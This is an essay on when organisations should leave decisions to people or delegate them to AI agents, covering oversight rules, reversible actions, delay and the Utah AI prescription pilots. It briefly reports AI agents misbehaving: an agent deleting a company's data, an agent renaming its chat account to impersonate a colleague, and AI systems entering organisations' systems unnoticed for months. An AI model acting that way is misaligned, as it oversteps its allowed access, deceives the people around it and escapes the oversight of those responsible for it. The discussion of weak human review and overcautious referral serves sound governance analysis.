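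A third reason is that someone should have to answer for the result. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as reaching an answer. But a person can answer for a decision without making it. A carmaker answers for its brakes, and a company director could answer for the choice to let an agent handle refunds. That is often fairer than blaming an employee who had ten seconds to approve an action. The argument is much stronger when the decision depends on permission or values, because the person who answers for it then contributes something that greater accuracy can't replace.

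Finally, delegation can be hard to reverse, because after a few years the firm may not employ anyone who still has the skill. Redwood Research expects competition to make reversal harder, since refusing to defer to AI on more and more decisions will become a serious disadvantage as systems improve. It concludes that people should plan for the handover, and warns that rushing it carries huge risks. People might defer to AI on some tasks but keep others, such as strategy, until later systems can do them well. Redwood also wants people to keep control of long-run questions about values.

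A firm can keep the ability to return work from AI agents to people by having people continue to do some of it. This is easy for frequent tasks like password resets, but if there are only 100 decisions a year, splitting them would give both the people and the agents too little practice.

### What the default can hide, and what it can cost

The most serious objection is that a person may be present without being in control. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask, and the policies then help to justify the use of faulty algorithms. Officials get a false sense of security, and both they and the software suppliers can avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

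Anthropic's testers blocked fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands, which shows how easily this could happen with agents. A firm that relied on those testers could truthfully report that a person had approved every action.

The objection is much weaker when someone makes only two decisions a week and has the documents and enough time. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, then submit both to public review before adopting the system. The firm could apply the same standard by planting test cases and counting how many its reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches almost none, their signature is not evidence that a decision is safe or that a human really made it.

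Delay can also do harm. Matt Pavelle, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States happen because patients don't take their medicine, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. If the deaths divide in the same proportion, this difficulty accounts for about 37,500 a year. Pavelle was promoting a product, and the 30% includes people who cannot afford their medicine, whom faster renewals would not help. Still, a rule meant to protect patients harms those who run out of heart medication while waiting for a doctor.

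It is right to count both the harm of waiting for a human and the harm of a wrong AI decision, and doing so can favor either delegation or human control. Delaying a stable patient's prescription renewal causes a common, well-understood harm, which strengthens the case for delegating renewals. That harm does little to justify letting an agent delete a company's records an hour sooner.

People may also make worse decisions, as most of the bail judges did when they overrode a formula. But that formula was based on thousands of similar cases, so the result doesn't show that an agent would do better than a person on a decision new to both.

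Leaving these decisions to people by default could also perpetuate itself, because agents that never decide can't build up the record that would justify delegation. The firm can partly avoid this by having the agent write down what it would do while a person makes the real decision. The firm would soon notice if the agent proposed something outrageous. The comparison is less useful when both choices are reasonable, because the firm sees only the result of the person's choice, and the agent's agreement with the person doesn't show that the agent was right.

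### What existing rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but this oversight doesn't require a person to make the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

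The article also says that developers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. That is a weak remedy, since urging Mackworth's observers to pay special attention had no effect. A stronger provision says that when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken match could deprive someone of their liberty.

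These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, but an amendment in force since July 27 delayed them until December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission. An agent that manages a car rental firm's bookings would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

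Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closer to making human decisions the default. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

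The word "solely" could let organizations avoid the rule by adding the kind of nominal human involvement that Green describes, but the EU's highest court has narrowed this loophole. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 22 applies now, but its future is under negotiation. The European Commission proposed loosening it in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states dropped the change from an early compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. They agreed on their overall position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on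 Digital Omnibus* that three-way talks among the EU institutions come next.

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment allows no exceptions, so no evidence about AI could overturn it. But it is a political statement, not a treaty, and has no way to check compliance. It also leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice that leaders receive.

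For conventional weapons, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither requires a person to approve each strike nor bans fully autonomous weapons. Most such weapons need realistic testing, as well as approval by senior officials before development and again before use in the field. Some operator-supervised defensive systems, including those that intercept sudden missile attacks, are exempt from the senior review because waiting for a person could lead to deaths.

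Suppliers can set a stricter default than the government does. In February 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to let them power fully autonomous weapons, saying current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to court.

| Rule | Does a person have to decide? | What can justify an exception? |
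|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, but a person must be able to override the system | Does not arise |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions about individuals | A contract, a law or consent |
| US–Chinese statement of 2024 | Yes, for nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Pentagon directive, 2023 version | Not for each strike | Testing and senior approval |

The Pentagon's directive is the only one of the four that makes permission depend on evidence of how well the system works. Under Article 22, a lender must involve a person in the decision unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent, no matter how good or bad its system is. That makes sense if the article exists to protect a person's right to be heard, but it makes Article 22 a poor model for deciding when an AI system is competent.

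### Making actions smaller, slower or reversible

A firm can often change an action so that it matters less who decides, most obviously by making the action reversible. For example, a cloud provider can disconnect a storage volume for two days before erasing it. If the volume holds live data, customers will complain within minutes, and an engineer can reconnect it. Engineers call this a scream test. The test would have turned the PocketOS deletion into a short outage, whether a person or an agent had ordered it.

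An agent's work is harder to undo once it has spread, and undoing it may not prevent the same mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. The runs came from collections of test tasks, so the proportions may differ in ordinary use, but in any setting a firm has to correct the cause of a mistake as well as its effects.

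Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent couldn't reach a colleague named Alex Turner, so it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Resetting the agent would not have restored the account's name. A restored agent may also repeat a payment, and a check for duplicates may miss it because the model writes the request afresh. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them together, but this works only for actions that the firm's own systems can reverse.

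Another way to limit the damage is to divide an action into smaller ones. Instead of sending a new supplier $1 million, an agent could send ten payments of $100,000, waiting for the supplier to confirm each one before sending the next. By Christiano's bound, this cuts the possible loss by about two-thirds. The benefit disappears if the agent sends all ten payments before learning any of the results. Some actions, such as publishing a confidential report, can't be divided.

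A delay is worth its cost if

chance of a mistake × share of mistakes noticed in time × loss

is greater than the cost of waiting. At the firm, 5% of rare consequential decisions are mistakes, and each costs $1 million. If half of them came to light within two days, a two-day delay would be worth up to $25,000 per decision. For an agent that got only 0.1% wrong, it would be worth $500. If nobody looks during those two days, it is worth nothing. The organisations whose systems Claude models entered in 2026 did not notice for months, so a waiting period needs something that makes the mistake visible, as disconnecting the volume does.

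### Letting the system refer cases to a person

In the first five months of Doctronic's trial, its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to clinicians. Because the trial was still in its first phase, the company's doctors reviewed the AI's decisions in both groups. According to Fierce Healthcare, the doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 31% of the referrals too cautious.

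Out of 1,000 requests, that means about 87 unnecessary referrals and 65 recommended renewals that the first doctor did not accept. Those 65 matter more, because under a referral rule alone no doctor would have seen them. Most were probably not dangerous. In those cases the first doctor had asked for more information, and a second doctor usually thought the renewal was fine. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals, leaving about 22 that neither approved. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic.

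The company saw that many referrals were too cautious and said it could tune the system to approve more medicines. That is reasonable while doctors check everything. Once doctors check only a sample, the clinicians who receive unnecessary referrals will still notice them, but most missed referrals will go unseen. A developer that responds to complaints will then gradually make the system refer too little.

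Referral based on the system's own doubt also fails when the system is confidently wrong, as Google DeepMind's fact checker was in more than half of its mistakes. Fixed triggers avoid that weakness. According to Bengio and colleagues, Singapore's framework for agents lists four: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks entirely. Fixed triggers produce more unnecessary referrals than a well-calibrated agent would. For a firm with only 100 rare consequential decisions a year, the extra referrals are manageable if the triggers are narrow, but a trigger as broad as "irreversible" would refer 8,000 actions at the rate Anthropic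 measured.

### Staged delegation in Utah

In October 2026, a second company, Nolla Health, announced that Utah had authorised a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. The pilot expands the system's authority in stages (ABC News, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, 2026). The last column of the table below applies the rule of three.

| Stage | What doctors do | Failure rate that a clean record could rule out |
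|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | Above about 3% |
| Up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly | Above about 0.6% |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a referral or side effect | Depends on how many are sampled |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events.

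A rate of 0.6% would still allow 600 serious mistakes among 100,000 patients. The pilot could also include no cases of a rare condition that looks like acne. If one patient in 10,000 has such a condition, there is only about a 5% chance that the first 500 patients include a case.

The two targets also measure less than they seem to. In the first stage, doctors stop bad prescriptions before they reach patients, so an absence of adverse events reflects the doctors as well as the AI. Suppose the AI wrote dangerous prescriptions for three of the first 100 patients and the doctors rejected all three. Nobody would be hurt, agreement would be 97%, and the system would meet both targets. This is why the state's written approval matters, since officials can ask what the disagreements were about. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that Doctronic rated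 each reported disagreement in its trial by risk, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate".

The way a company counts agreement can decide whether it passes. Doctronic's system would have missed a 95% target if only the first doctor's opinion counted, with 91% agreement, but would have met it with 97% if either doctor's approval was enough. The number of cases reviewed later also matters. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* described a review of the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare later described the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. If reviewers found no mistakes, checking all 1,000 would rule out an error rate above 0.3%, while checking 100 would rule out only a rate above 3%.

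Doctors also disputed who should have a say before such a trial starts. In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for Doctronic's programme to be suspended immediately, saying it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly, and later set up a joint working group with the board. Green's proposal would have put that review before the start of the trial.

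Staged delegation is sensible for acne. Nolla chose the condition because it is well understood and low-risk, and there are enough patients to fill the early stages quickly. Rare, consequential decisions have none of these advantages. The firm would need a year to reach 100 decisions and five years to reach 500, by which time it would probably have replaced its AI model several times.

### Which approach suits which decision

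Firms should usually start by making actions reversible or smaller, because this limits the damage from both people's and agents' mistakes, and the firm doesn't need to know which of them decides better. This approach suits deletions, payments and grants of access. A delay suits actions that the firm can't reverse but that can wait, as long as someone will review them in the meantime.

When waiting for a person's decision would be dangerous, people at the firm have to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do alone. During a cyberattack, for example, they could let the agent disconnect an infected server immediately, since an engineer can reconnect it later, but not let it wipe the server or strike back at the attacker.

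Staged delegation works better for frequent, similar decisions whose results appear soon. Referral suits mixed work in which most cases are routine, provided that fixed triggers catch the irreversible actions and the reviewer receives few enough cases to read each one properly.

A human default is reasonable for decisions that are irreversible, cannot be split into smaller steps, can wait and have no close precedents. The case for it is clearest when the open question is about permission or values. When the decision depends on a prediction that nobody can make well, keeping a person in charge will not make the answer more accurate. It does keep someone accountable and prevents thousands of copies of an AI system from making the same mistake at once, but the firm may gain more by choosing an option it can still change later.

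As the firm gets better at redesigning its decisions, it will leave fewer of them to people. If it can make 80 of its 100 decisions reversible, its reviewers will face one of the remaining 20 about every two and a half weeks. They will have time to consider each one carefully but will get much less practice, so the firm would have to rehearse these decisions more often than it makes them.
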